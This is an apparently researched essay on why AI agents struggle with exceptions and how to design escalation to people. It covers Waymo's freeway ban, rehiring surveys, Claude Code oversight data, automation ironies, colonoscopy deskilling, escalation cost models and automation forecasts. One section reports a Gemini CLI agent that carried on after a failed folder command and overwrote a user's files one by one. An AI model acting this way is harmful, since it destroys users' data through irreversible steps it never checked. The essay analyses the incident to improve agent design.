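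These changes should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake could make every car send a different question at once. San Francisco had some warning that the human backup was weak. During another emergency in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to Waymo's hotline without getting effective help, and the company addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text. New rules may force some improvement. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* sets limits of 30 seconds for answering first responders and two minutes for directing cars to leave an emergency area.

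### Construction zones and the freeway ban

Waymo's trouble on freeways is harder to blame on staffing. California restricted Waymo's freeway service in May 2026 after problems that included trouble in construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, made changes and gradually restored the service from late July. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, as Nusca reports. Several had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo again paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

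This suggests that a company may have to fix the same kind of exception more than once. Designers of self-driving cars expect construction zones, but workers arrange cones, signs and barriers differently at each one, so a regulator's single category may include hundreds of different exceptions for the software. A fix for the closures that caused trouble in May would not necessarily cover those in November.

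Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Yet the DMV called its cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways. This is probably the clearest case so far of exceptions limiting an automated system that performed well on average.

But the limit applied only to freeways, and Waymo's cars continued to carry passengers on city streets, where exceptions are common. In September 2026, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, its busiest month there, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Exceptions have so far prevented full autonomy in the strict sense, since people still answer questions and retrieve cars, but Waymo runs a large service with far fewer people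 than a conventional taxi company would need as drivers.

### Klarna's return to human customer service

Some offices and call centres have also pulled back from AI. Klarna, a Swedish instalment-payment company, introduced a customer service chatbot in early 2024. It soon announced that the chatbot was handling two-thirds of customer chats and doing the work of 700 people. In 2025, Klarna began recruiting human agents again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had relied too heavily on the chatbot to cut costs (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*, Associated Press).

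Exceptions may have contributed. A Klarna spokesperson told Hong (2026, *‘AI rebounding’*) that people were needed "for complex, sensitive cases". But a sensitive case needn't be an exception. Lenders often deal with customers who have lost a job and can't make a payment. The procedure may cover this fully, but the customer may still want to talk to a person.

Siemiatkowski's admission suggests that cost-cutting is the better explanation. Klarna had saved money by accepting worse service, then decided the service had become too poor. Publicity may also have exaggerated the original success and the reversal. Klarna was preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to advertise its use of AI and then to reassure customers. It described the new hires as a "small number" of highly skilled people and kept the chatbot.

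### Ford's experienced engineers

In June 2026, Ford said that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control performed worse than expected. The total includes promotions, so it isn't a count of engineers Ford had dismissed and rehired, although some accounts describe the 350 as returning.

A Ford representative said that the engineers "carry the hard-earned wisdom of decades of design". This remark fits the argument about exceptions if the tools missed unusual defects that an experienced engineer would have recognised from an earlier model. It would fit equally well if the tools often missed common defects, or flagged so many good parts that nobody trusted them. Neither Hong nor Bussewitz gives examples of what went wrong, so poor average performance by the tools is at least as likely an explanation as missed unusual defects.

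Ford also said that AI had helped improve its quality and that it wanted to combine the tools with its engineers' expertise. Its approach therefore resembles that of the car factories that kept most of their robots and returned some of the work to people.

### Surveys of rehiring

SHL, a British company that sells tests for hiring and assessing staff, surveyed 2,036 American and British workers to try to measure how common reversals are beyond the two famous companies. The survey attracted wide attention in October 2026. Among the American respondents, 19.1% said their employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. Across both countries, the figure was 16%.

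The survey implies that almost one in five of all the Americans questioned had lost a job to AI and been invited back. About 160 million people work in the United States, so the same share of the whole workforce would be about 30 million. Hong's headline instead gives nearly 20% as the share of replaced workers whom employers are asking back.

The survey's figure is hard to believe. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced redundancies, counted 54,836 American job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025 and 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026. The survey's figure implies about 170 times as many people as these totals combined, even without counting workers who weren't asked back. Challenger's count misses many small companies and any employer that doesn't mention AI, but these omissions probably don't explain such a large gap. Some respondents may have counted a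 change of duties as being replaced, or the people who answered may have been unusual.

SHL sells tools for assessing people's abilities, so it also benefits from the idea that companies dismiss people without understanding those abilities. It says employers changed their minds because the AI "doesn't deliver", but it surveyed workers, who may not know their employer's reasons. The survey is reasonable evidence that some reversals happen, but very weak evidence of how many.

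A July survey by Robert Half, a recruitment firm, asked managers. Among those in the United States whose organisations had eliminated jobs because of AI, 32% said that they had later reinstated the same or similar roles. They could give several reasons:

| Reason for reinstating roles | Share of managers who had done so |
|---|---|
| The job needed knowledge of the organisation or its context that AI could not replace | 40% |
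| The job depended on managing relationships | 39% |
| Demand for the company's products or services had risen | 39% |
| The work needed more human oversight and quality control than expected | 38% |

Of these reasons, knowledge of the organisation, such as a clerk's memory that two suppliers have merged, is the closest to exception handling. Since 40% of 32% is about 13%, roughly one in eight managers whose organisations had cut jobs reinstated some of them at least partly for this reason. Among the other reasons, rising demand is unrelated to AI's failures, while oversight could mean catching rare exceptions or correcting frequent, ordinary mistakes.

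Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it too has an interest in the result. A manager who restored one job in a hundred would count the same as one who restored them all. The other 68% had not restored any jobs, although some may later.

Bussewitz points out that companies have reasons to keep reversals quiet, particularly if shareholders welcomed the original cuts. She also reports that experts say many companies have never properly documented procedures such as bookkeeping. A company without that documentation could easily mistake routine corrections, like those at the manufacturer that Strong and Miller studied, for work that needs human judgement.

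### How often agents stop and users interrupt

In February 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which examines how people share work with its programming agent, Claude Code. The agent normally asks for approval before certain actions, but users can let it act without asking. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between user messages.) They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for problems, which gives the agent more autonomy but still leaves a person checking its work.

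Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often. Anthropic sorted the reasons for both:

- The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13% of cases and to ask for missing passwords or access in 12%.
- Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

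Few of these look like unanticipated exceptions. A choice between two reasonable designs is a normal part of programming, and a missing password is a fault in the setup. Missing context is a better candidate, but it also includes ordinary facts the user forgot to mention. Most of the human help in this data therefore seems to go into deciding what the user wants, which would be necessary even if nothing unusual happened.

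The need for help also appeared to fall. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it less likely that growing trust in the agent explains the whole decline.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and mistakes in programming are unusually easy to catch and reverse because developers can test code and restore earlier versions. The data also include only the questions the agent asked and the mistakes users noticed, so they can't show how many questions it should have asked or how much went wrong while nobody intervened. In the tests by Trinh and colleagues, the best agents found only about half of the missing information they needed.

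### A failed command that nobody noticed

A well-documented accident in July 2025 shows what such a record can miss. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on a computer. He asked it to move the contents of a folder of programming experiments into a new folder.

The agent ran a command to create the new folder. According to Gupta's reconstruction, the command failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. It then moved the files one by one to a folder that did not exist. When the destination folder is missing, Windows can treat its name as a new name for the file. Each file therefore received the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last remained.

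Gupta was watching but had no obvious reason to interrupt, because the commands looked like the ones he had asked for. The agent detected the problem only when it later looked for the files and couldn't find them. It then wrote that it had failed him "completely and catastrophically".

The original problem was a minor fault. If the agent had detected it, it could have tried again to create the folder. The fault became destructive because the usual procedure for moving files no longer had its usual effect, and the agent's instructions didn't require it to check. The invoice that passes every check while the money goes to the wrong account follows the same pattern, except that Gupta discovered the problem within minutes.

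A single accident can't establish how often agents lose files, and Google's models have improved since then, but this one shows that an agent can cause permanent damage without a rare event or a difficult decision. Gupta concluded that the agent should have checked the result of each change before making the next one, which here would have meant listing the folders once before moving the first file.

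## Designing escalation to people

An agent that detects a problem in time still needs someone who can solve it. That person may not be as skilled or attentive as the clerks who used to do the whole job, for reasons that Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

### The people who receive the hard cases

Bainbridge wrote about industrial process plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automated the tasks they could and left operators with whatever remained, which nobody had planned as a job. The operators then had to take over when something went wrong, even though automation had made them worse at doing so.

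Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. Operators also find it hard to recall how the plant behaves if they rarely need that knowledge, and they acquire it mainly by acting and seeing what happens. They also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time.

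These problems may have gone unnoticed in the first automated plants, because their operators had learned the work by hand. Bainbridge worried that later operators would not have those skills. A clerk hired after the invoice agent was introduced may never have processed an ordinary invoice, and so would have little idea what a normal one from a particular supplier looks like.

Having someone watch the system doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An automatic alarm has to monitor the system instead, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. A human monitor is therefore a poor substitute for an AI agent asking questions when it should.

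Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and it applies best to emergencies that unfold in seconds or minutes. She also concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. An invoice can usually wait an hour, so a clerk who no longer knows the work well may just need longer to read the file. But it's easy to underestimate how long that reading takes. If a case takes 20 minutes, the clerk may spend most of that time finding out what the agent already knew.

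Psychologists call this loss of contact with a task the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it in people doing a navigation task using an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. After the expert system failed, lower awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from working through the problem to passively receiving answers. Their result is a reason to leave people some real decisions. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) later explored levels of automation between fully manual and fully automatic control.

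### Doctors who got used to AI

A study of colonoscopy provides newer evidence about skills. Doctors use the procedure to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, and AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The tool switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

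The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to work without the tool.

However, the study compared two periods rather than randomising patients. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and other changes over time as possible explanations. The number of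 advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large fall.

In a Norwegian trial, by contrast, neither experienced nor less experienced doctors did significantly worse after losing an AI tool than before getting it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the tool, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool and was 36.3% afterwards. Among the six experienced doctors, it changed little, from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%.

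Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, because they tested doctors after removing the tool, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A loss of skill could also have been hidden in the Norwegian study, because its measure ignores the smallest polyps and the less experienced doctors were still learning. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

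Escalation is more like the Polish case, since the clerk alternates between the agent's work and cases the agent can't handle. It could also erode skills faster, because a clerk who receives only exceptions stops doing the ordinary work, while the Polish doctors still did every examination themselves.

### Jidoka: stopping when something is wrong

Toyota deals with the problem of watching machines through *jidoka*, often translated as "automation with a human touch". The idea comes from the looms of Sakichi Toyoda, whose son founded the car company. A broken thread on an ordinary loom could spoil a length of cloth before anyone noticed, so a worker had to watch for it. Toyoda's automatic loom stopped itself when a thread broke, which let one worker look after dozens of looms. In a car factory, the method has four steps:

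1. A machine or a worker detects something abnormal, such as a part that doesn't fit.
2. The machine stops, or the worker pulls a cord. The cord first calls a team leader, and the line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches a set point.
3. They correct the immediate fault so that production can continue.
4. They look for the cause by asking why the fault happened, then why that happened, until they find something they can change to prevent it from recurring.

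The repair of Toyota's Land Cruiser welding line followed roughly these steps. Volkswagen's Hall 54 could detect faults, stop and restart, but it kept stopping.

Much of this also applies to AI agents. People don't have to watch an agent that stops and asks, and an error caught at its source can't spread to later work. The fourth step is even more useful when many copies of an agent can share the fix.

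The first step, detecting the abnormality, carries over less well to AI agents. A simple mechanism can detect a broken thread because the thread goes slack, but a misleading invoice that passes every check gives no comparable signal. Designers can use jidoka to decide what should happen after a machine detects an abnormality, but it doesn't make an agent better at recognising one.

Stopping can also do harm. A stopped loom loses only some production, but Waymo's waiting cars blocked emergency vehicles during the San Francisco power cut. An agent that has cancelled a customer's flight but not yet booked the new one can't safely stop there either. It should ask before cancelling, so designers have to work out the safe stopping points in advance.

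Bainbridge suggested that a system should shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. If it isn't, as with an aircraft in flight, something must keep the process stable. People can do that when they have several minutes to work out what is happening, but failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the system.

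### When an agent should ask

Suppose that an agent has a probability p of getting a case wrong, that an error costs C, and that asking a person costs c. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost of errors is pC. It should therefore ask when

pC > c, or p > c/C.

In the invoice example, this gives the 4% threshold mentioned earlier ($20 divided by $500). The threshold would be 0.4% if an error cost $5,000 and 40% if it cost $50.

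This assumes that the person is always right. If the person gets a share h of the cases wrong, asking costs c + hC and the threshold becomes h + c/C. A clerk who gets 2% of escalated cases wrong raises it from 4% to 6%, and one who gets 10% wrong raises it to 14%. If helpers lose their skills, the agent should ask them less often, which would give them even less practice.

The rule also needs a separate estimate of p for each case. An agent that reports 98% confidence on every invoice may be perfectly calibrated, but it never asks, so its 200 errors a month cost $100,000. If it could identify those 200 invoices, asking about them would cost $4,000.

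Real agents are somewhere between these extremes. The table applies the 4% threshold to agents with different discrimination scores, which measure how well an agent's doubts pick out its failures. It assumes the agent gets every exception wrong if it doesn't ask, and that its level of doubt follows two bell curves of equal width, one for ordinary invoices and one for exceptions.

| Discrimination score | Exceptions escalated | Ordinary invoices escalated | Monthly cost of errors and questions |
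|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 0% | 0% | $100,000 |
| 0.75 | 39% | 11% | $84,000 |
| 0.9 | 70% | 10% | $52,000 |
| 0.95 | 80% | 7% | $37,000 |
| 1 (perfect) | 100% | 0% | $4,000 |

In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the best agents scored about 0.75. At that level, following the rule exactly achieves only about a sixth of the possible saving. The bell curves probably also make the agent look better than it is, because some exceptions, such as the merged supplier's invoice, can look more normal than most ordinary invoices.

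An agent that can't tell which cases it will get wrong can still decide when to ask a person based on the size of the possible loss. If it errs on 2% of invoices of every size, and asking costs $20, then asking is worthwhile whenever an error would cost more than $1,000. Fixed rules can also help, because they don't depend on the agent's ability to predict its errors. For example, a company might require a person to confirm every change of bank account, however confident the agent is. But such rules catch only problems that somebody anticipated.

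### One clerk and a change of format

The rule treats the cost of asking as fixed, but that cost depends on how busy the person is. The company's 10,000 invoices a month include 200 exceptions, which is 1.25 an hour over 160 working hours. A clerk who resolves three cases an hour can easily keep up. If cases arrive at random and vary in length as simple queueing models assume, they wait about 14 minutes on average before the clerk starts on them.

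Waits grow much faster than the number of cases. At 2.5 cases an hour the clerk still has some time to spare, but the average wait is 100 minutes. Above three an hour the queue never stops growing. False alarms alone can push the rate that high. The agent that scored 0.75 would escalate more than seven cases an hour, most of them ordinary invoices, which is enough to keep more than two clerks fully occupied.

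Now suppose a popular accounting program changes its invoice format, and the agent starts to escalate 20% of invoices instead of 2%. Cases arrive at 12.5 an hour, and the backlog grows by 9.5 an hour. After one eight-hour day, 76 cases are waiting. Even if engineers fix the agent overnight, new exceptions keep arriving at 1.25 an hour, so the clerk reduces the backlog by only 1.75 an hour. Clearing it takes more than a working week. The company would need five clerks to keep up during the change.

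Hiring four more clerks for such days would be wasteful, because nearly all of the new cases raise the same question. A better system would group them, ask the clerk once whether the new format is acceptable, and apply the answer to the rest. Grouping is easy when the cases share an obvious feature such as a layout, but risky when they only look alike, since one wrong answer could affect hundreds of invoices.

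The threshold should also rise when the clerk can't answer every question. Suppose a new question would displace one that would have saved the company $100 after the cost of the clerk's time. Asking then costs $120 instead of $20, and the threshold rises from 4% to 24%. Whether an agent should ask therefore depends on what other agents are asking.

### Many agents, one person

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when agents should ask a person for help. Each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information. In each period it can search existing records for it, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send a question to a person who serves all the agents, is available only some of the time, and answers at most one question per period. The aim is to minimise the total cost of delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

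An agent with other useful work should sometimes ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while it works. In one example, the person is available half the time and the records contain the answer half the time. Adding one unit of work raises the chance from 50% to 75% that the person will have to answer, yet asking at once still has the lowest total cost. Agents should also be able to keep searching after they ask and withdraw the question if they find the answer. This can lower the total cost even though the person ends up answering more questions. Companies should therefore be careful about judging an agent by how rarely it interrupts people.

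The model also shows that no priority score based on each task alone can always put the questions in the best order. In Wang and colleagues' example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C.

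Finding the best plan takes too much computation when there are many tasks, so Wang and colleagues devised a shortcut. It adds up the penalty for each task on its own and the penalty for the delay each pair of tasks would cause each other by sharing the person. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the shortcut's total penalty was on average 0.07% higher than the best plan's, and 18% to 31% lower than that of simple rules such as always asking. Its advantage over a similar method that ignores the queue grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

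The researchers also tried it with AI agents that chose suppliers. When the person was available in a quarter of periods and searching was expensive, the shortcut saved 11% on average compared with ignoring the queue, though the saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. When the person was always available, the two methods cost about the same.

The model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that agents never guess, which leaves out two of the hardest parts of escalation. In the supplier test, a script gave the answers and the agents made no mistakes in 640 choices. In other tests, agents often guessed when they should have asked. The model is therefore a good guide to dividing a person's time among sensible questions, but not to whether agents will ask them.

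### Errors that nobody can undo

A company could recover from all the costs described so far. Some errors, however, end the attempt, so an agent can't learn to avoid them by trial and error. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), by Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, examines whether an agent can learn to avoid such errors while asking for help less and less often.

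In their model, an agent faces a long series of situations. In each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these chances. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. Ideally, as the series gets longer, both the regret and the share of situations in which the agent asks fall towards zero.

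The paper assumes that advice carries over between similar situations, which it calls local generalisation. If the mentor approved an action in one situation, taking that action in another reduces safety by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

The first result is that, even with this assumption, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, including when the mentor would certainly have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own correct action. An agent that rarely asks never learns the correct action in most regions and has to guess. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but the agent makes so many that a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

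In the second result, regret and the rate of asking can both fall to zero if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes aren't catastrophic. Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with situations that aren't too concentrated on particular points. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of decisions the class can produce. The agent follows its best estimate of the mentor's policy, but asks when a situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering.

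Gulati and colleagues give only half of Plaut's result when they cite it as proof that agents must keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe. This is true in general but not when the mentor's policy is learnable. The invoice agent can gradually stop asking if the company's decisions about odd suppliers follow some pattern, but not if every merger needs its own arbitrary decision. The guarantee also depends on the mentor's policy staying fixed, so a reorganisation that changed the company's rules would break it.

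In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the positive result to agents that must also do useful work, in settings where their actions can have permanent effects. On average, such an agent eventually does nearly as well as its mentor. It may do no better, so this kind of guarantee would not have helped the Waymo car whose assistant gave the wrong answer about a school bus.

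The agent may also need help for a very long time. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on questions over T situations grows in proportion to T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). Ignoring constants, the limit is about 3% of the first million situations when n is 1 and 53% when n is 10, and an invoice has more than ten relevant features. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and no such measure exists. They suggest that starting with a set of existing examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

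### Which design choices have support

The evidence supports six design choices, but researchers have tested few of them directly on AI agents.

| Design choice | Main support | Tested with AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Make actions reversible | The escalation threshold | No direct comparison |
| Provide a safe waiting state | Jidoka and mathematical proofs | In use in robotaxis, with mixed results |
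| Give the person a useful summary | Bainbridge; Endsley and Kiris | No |
| Keep spare capacity | Queueing theory | Only sharing one person's time, in simulations and a small trial |
| Let staff practise | Bainbridge and the Polish colonoscopy study | No |
| Feed resolved cases back | Toyota's welding line; fine-tuning on people's decisions | Yes, on hypothetical cases |

Errors cost less when actions are reversible, so the agent needs to ask less often. If a company cut the average cost of an error from $500 to $50 by holding payments to changed accounts for three days, the threshold would rise from 4% to 40%. But a delay helps only if someone discovers the error in time, so the company should use the three days to contact the supplier.

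A waiting state matters most when nobody is available to answer. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent with no mentor that can either do nothing or follow a policy that works well in familiar situations. The agent can learn when to act if situations come from a fixed distribution, but not if every situation is far from anything familiar. In the model, doing nothing is the cautious choice. That is reasonable when an invoice isn't due for a week, but wrong when a car is blocking an ambulance.

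A summary could save a clerk much of the time spent catching up. It should probably state what the agent was trying to do, what it has already done, what doesn't fit, and what will happen if nobody replies. But it may pass on the agent's mistakes. An agent that has misread an account number will write a clear and convincing summary containing the wrong number, so the clerk also needs the original documents. Bainbridge suspected that people learn little from information presented so well that they don't have to think about it. Researchers could test this by giving clerks the full file, a correct summary, or a summary with a planted error, and comparing their decisions.

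Bainbridge recommended that operators practice by controlling the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or by using a simulator if that isn't possible. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she thought training should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. A little practice may not be enough, since the doctors in the Polish study regularly worked without AI and their unaided detection rate still fell.

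Clerks who handle escalations can use their spare time to stay in practice. At 1.25 cases an hour, the clerk in the example is free for about 93 hours a month, enough to process about 1,100 ordinary invoices at five minutes each, or 11% of the total. If the company picks these invoices at random and hides the agent's answers, the clerk stays familiar with normal work and the company learns how often the agent misses an exception. If the agent misses 60 exceptions a month, the sample would include six or seven of them. The clerk can put this work aside whenever a real question arrives.

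Feeding resolved cases back to the agent is the software version of jidoka's fourth step, and it has the best experimental support of the six. That support comes from fine-tuning models on people's decisions about hypothetical cases such as the torn shirt. The study did not measure whether an agent at work then escalated fewer cases. A company should also keep each resolved case as a permanent test for new models. A second person should check each answer before it becomes a rule, because a clerk's mistake would otherwise spread quickly to every copy of the agent.

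## What exceptions imply for forecasts of automation

Forecasts of automation often predict it too soon, and exceptions are one possible reason. A forecast is early if what it describes happens later than predicted, and wrong if it never happens or happens so differently that the forecast was no guide to it. It can take decades to tell whether a forecast was early or wrong.

### Assembly workers and welders

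In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations. Machine-learning researchers judged whether each of 70 of these occupations could be automated. A statistical model then extended their judgements to the rest, using standard descriptions of the dexterity, creativity and social skill that each job needs.

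Krzywdzinski quotes the forecast probability of automation for typical jobs in the car industry. It was 98% for assembly workers, 94% for welders and over 90% for several kinds of machine operator, but in the low single digits for engineers and software developers.

Final assembly has changed much less than the 98% figure suggests. Volkswagen's model plant for electric cars automates about 30% of final assembly, the level Wolfsburg had reached in the 1990s. The figure for welders looks more accurate, but most car body shops had passed 90% automation long before 2013, so in that industry it partly described automation that had already happened. Meanwhile, AI has moved quickly into programming. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in September 2026 that AI now writes close to 100% of the code at many companies, although they still need software engineers.

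Frey and Osborne estimated whether technology could do a job, "perhaps" within a decade or two, but declined to predict how many jobs companies would actually automate. Their estimates are therefore not quite forecasts, which makes them hard to score. The two decades end in 2033, and car assembly is far behind that schedule, but the estimate may still prove early rather than wrong. Standard job descriptions also list normal tasks and contain little about crooked threads or badly fitting parts, so a model built on them would tend to miss the cost of exceptions.

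### Self-driving cars

Predictions about self-driving cars are easier to score because many had dates.

| Forecast | What happened | Early or wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began carrying selected members of the public in 2017 with a person behind the wheel. It opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. | About right for supervised cars, three years early for driverless ones |
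| Mark Fields of Ford, 2016: Ford will have cars without steering wheels in a ride-hailing service by 2021 | Ford stopped funding Argo AI, its self-driving partner, in 2022. | Early for the industry, wrong for Ford |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides will be in self-driving cars within five years, and private car ownership will all but end in major American cities by 2025 | People still drove nearly all Lyft rides in 2021, and private cars remained common in 2025. | Early at best about rides, wrong about ownership |
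| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019: Tesla will have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car. | Early by at least several years |

Brin's forecast shows how much depends on whether a person is still present. Zimmer's forecast about car ownership might still have failed with perfect software, because people also keep cars for child seats, luggage and trips out of town.

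Unusual situations probably explain much of the delay in driverless service. Prospect, a British magazine, cites them as one reason self-driving cars took far longer to develop than people expected. Software can drive a chosen demonstration route perfectly and still fail every few hundred miles elsewhere, and the executives who made optimistic forecasts had seen many good demonstrations. They also had cars, shares or rides to sell, so some of their optimism may have had nothing to do with misjudging exceptions.

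These four predictions are a biased sample, because people remember bold forecasts that failed. Other forecasts have underestimated automation. In 2002, for example, the Boston Fed doubted that machines would soon steer through traffic.

### Why average success predicts adoption too early

Suppose an agent fails on 20% of tasks today and its failure rate halves every year. It will reach 90% success in one year, 99% in a little over four years and 99.9% in under eight. If companies are waiting for 99%, a forecaster who assumes they will adopt the agent at 90% will be more than three years early.

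If an agent's failure rate halves every T years, cutting it from f to g takes T × log₂(f/g) years. The delay depends as much on the pace of improvement as on the required standard. If failures halved every four months instead of every year, the time needed to go from 90% to 99% success would fall to about 13 months.

Companies may also gain little from an agent until they stop checking its work. Suppose checking an answer takes 60% as long as doing the task, and a person redoes every task the agent gets wrong. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the company spends 60% of the original time on checking and 10% on redoing work, so it saves 30%. With 99% success, it saves 39%. But if the company then trusts the agent enough to stop checking, it saves all of the time and has to accept the consequences of getting 1% of tasks wrong.

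In this example, most of the savings come when the company starts to trust the agent, and the agent's average success rate doesn't show when that will happen. A forecaster who expects savings to rise in proportion to the success rate will overestimate them at first, and may later underestimate them because the company's need for staff can fall suddenly after years of small changes.

### When one step holds up the rest

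In some economic models, one weak step limits a whole process. Michael Kremer published the best known of these in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In an O-ring model, the quality of the product depends on the quality of every step multiplied together. In a stricter weak-link model, the product is only as good as its worst step. In both models, improving nine steps out of ten does little good if the tenth usually fails.

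*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) applies the O-ring idea to AI. In its model, the benefit of automating a step depends on whether neighboring steps can join the same block of AI work. The gains come only when AI is good enough to make longer blocks worthwhile.

In an invented example, a process has five consecutive steps that each cost $3 when a person does them, for a total of $15. An agent costs almost nothing to run, but a person must check each block of steps it completes, which costs $2 regardless of the block's length. The check always catches errors, and people then redo the whole block by hand.

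If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes all five about 95% of the time. The company pays $2 for one check and an average of 74 cents for redoing failures, so the process costs $2.74. If the agent can't do the third step, a person does it for $3 and the agent's work splits into two blocks, each with its own check, which raises the total to $7.24. Leaving a fifth of the work to people therefore reduces the company's saving by more than a third.

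In this example, running all five steps as one block is cheapest only if the agent gets each step right more than about 93% of the time. Below that, the company does better to split the work and pay for more checks. An improvement from 90% to 95% could therefore change how a company organises the work, as well as how many errors it has to fix.

O-ring models explain why the last unautomated step in a process matters so much, but they don't show that exceptions are usually what keeps it unautomated. A legally required signature or a visit to a warehouse can also keep a step from being automated.

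The models also differ on whether people will always have to do the last step. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) proves that if machines' productivity at every task grows without bound as data accumulate, the economy becomes fully automated in the limit, even when its tasks depend heavily on one another. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves that people keep doing an essential physical task if replacing them would take more computing power than will ever exist.

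Both results follow from their assumptions, and neither gives a date for reaching the limit. For exceptions, the assumption about data is the doubtful one. An agent that processes millions of invoices soon has plenty of data about ordinary ones, but some kinds of exception may occur only once a year at a single company. The limit may therefore exist but be too far away to help a forecaster.

### The case for slow diffusion

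*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the fullest argument that AI will spread slowly. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish inventing a method, such as language models, from developing products that use it and from adopting those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but product development and adoption each have their own speed limits.

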